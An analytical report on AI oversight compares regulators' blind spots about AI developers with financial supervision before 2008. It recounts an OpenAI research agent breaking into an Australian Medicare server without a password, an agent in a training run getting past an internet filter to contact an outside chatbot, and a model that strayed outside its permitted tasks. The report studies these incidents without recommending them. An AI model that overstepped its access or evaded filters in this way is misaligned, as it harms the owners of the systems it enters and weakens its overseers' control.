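OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had found a way around the site's blocks. His deputy called the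 impact relatively minor.

This was an ordinary research task, unlike the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so a pre-release assessment of a public model would not have covered it.

The delay had a different cause at each stage, and the causes match several of the data gaps officials faced before 2008. For the first 54 days, the evidence was in OpenAI's records but nobody had looked at it. The company found the breach only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs. The Australian government did not learn of the breach for another 29 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to warn people even with partial information.

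After the email arrived, one agency had the information while others that needed it did not. OpenAI had written to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and staff there took almost 36 hours to deal with the message. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news took a few more days to reach the officials responsible for national cybersecurity. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

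A reporting rule like the EU's would have shortened the second delay. If OpenAI had treated the breach as serious, the five-day deadline, counted from 12 August, would have required a report to an authority by 17 August, more than three weeks earlier. The rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the deadline starts only when the developer knows of the breach. A duty to monitor agents while they work would have helped more at that stage. California's rule would probably not have required a report, since the breach injured no one.

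Australia was in much the same position as Britain was with Icesave. It had no supervisory power over the company whose agent entered its systems, and it depended on that company or a foreign authority to tell it about the entry. Unlike Britain, it did not have to pay for the failure, because the damage was small. The Australian government is considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

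OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations around the world of similar incidents. Each knows about its own case, and OpenAI has the list. When the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn, it asked, among other things, how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. OpenAI's count may still be incomplete. In the week before the inquiry's hearing, the company said it was using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

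### What nobody counts about the use of AI

An authority could learn from incident reports what had gone wrong, but not how much could go wrong at once. To estimate that, it would need to know roughly how many agents are running, what systems and data they can access, and which businesses depend on which models. Neither the AI Act nor California's law requires regular reports of this information. The AI Act does use a model's number of users, but as one of the criteria for deciding whether the model belongs in the class with the strictest requirements.

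In a hypothetical case, 40 hospitals buy their appointment software from eight small companies, five hospitals from each, and six of the companies run their software on the same AI model. Each contract names only a hospital and a software company, not the model. If the Commission used the AI Office's existing powers to order the model withdrawn, 30 hospitals would lose their appointment systems on the same day. An official who does not know this may order a withdrawal that does great damage. An official who suspects it but has no figures may hesitate to order one at all, much as American officials struggled to plan for Lehman's failure without knowing who would be owed what.

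Even the figures that developers hand over are hard to check. The campaign groups that wrote to EU leaders pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The banking equivalent would be checking the inputs to a bank's risk model as well as the capital ratio it produces.

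### What financial authorities collect about AI

Financial authorities have gone further, though only for their own sector. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the FSA's successors, surveyed British financial firms and found that 75% already used AI. Outside suppliers provided about a third of the uses. Three companies accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named.

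The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which Britain set up after the crisis to watch the whole financial system, drew on the survey in an April 2025 paper. The committee asked what would happen if many lenders relied on a model with the same weakness, or if trading programs reacted to a shock in the same way. Both questions concern common exposure, which no examiner could assess from one bank's records. Unlike the Bank's staff before 2008, the committee can order regulators to take certain steps, such as limiting risky mortgage lending.

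Since 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and pass it to the authorities. EU authorities combined the registers to identify 19 suppliers as critical in November 2025 and brought them under direct oversight. The list included Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Authorities could do the same for hospitals or electricity companies, though each would have another form to fill in.

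These efforts are also incomplete. In October 2025 the FSB reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI. Many relied on surveys, and the lack of common definitions made it hard to compare figures across countries. *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB* (Seers, 2026) reports on an August 2026 letter to G20 ministers from Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair and governor of the Bank of England. Bailey said that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, and warned that finance's dependence on a few technology companies could undermine confidence across the whole system.

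The FSB aimed its own remedy mostly at individual firms. In June it consulted on safeguards for AI agents, citing a survey in which 52% of financial respondents reported using agents, although 29% were only running pilots (Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026)). The final version in October contained 12 practices on matters such as the board's role and the assessment of each use of AI (PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026)). Even if every bank followed these practices perfectly, they might all choose the same model.

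### Who could have stopped a developer

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning resembles that of national supervisors before 2008 who were reluctant to act alone.

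Later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some of their work.

| When in 2026 | What the developer did | Who could have compelled it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | No authority had a clear power to do so |
| August | Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks | No authority had a clear power to do so |
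| September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | No authority had a clear power to do so |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests | The European Commission, for the EU market |

The Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal in Europe, but it has no clear authority over a training run in California, and the incidents that led to the pauses happened during training and testing. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its law, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. OpenAI was spending about that much every two days on its review of past incidents.

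Fining companies for breaking promises may also lead them to promise less. If Anthropic had left its pledge to pause in its framework and then broken it, California could have sought a penalty. Once the company had changed the framework and published its reasons, California could no longer enforce the pledge. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the framework for this reason, but every developer that writes one now has an incentive to promise less.

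According to Seers, the US government tightly controlled the rollout of Anthropic's Mythos model and at one point limited it to US nationals. With that much influence, it could probably also have pressed a company to stop training, though by late September Trump was saying publicly that America would not put on the brakes. In Britain, Bailey called for an AI "kill switch" ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026).

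The pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes act without being forced to. OpenAI gave up time and a planned product while its rivals were releasing new models. But it acted after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and it decided for itself when to start again. On 20 September, 23 days after it resumed its largest planned run, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run and disclosed the incident within five days, compared with 83 days between the Medicare breach and its email to Australia. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and no outside body had to agree.
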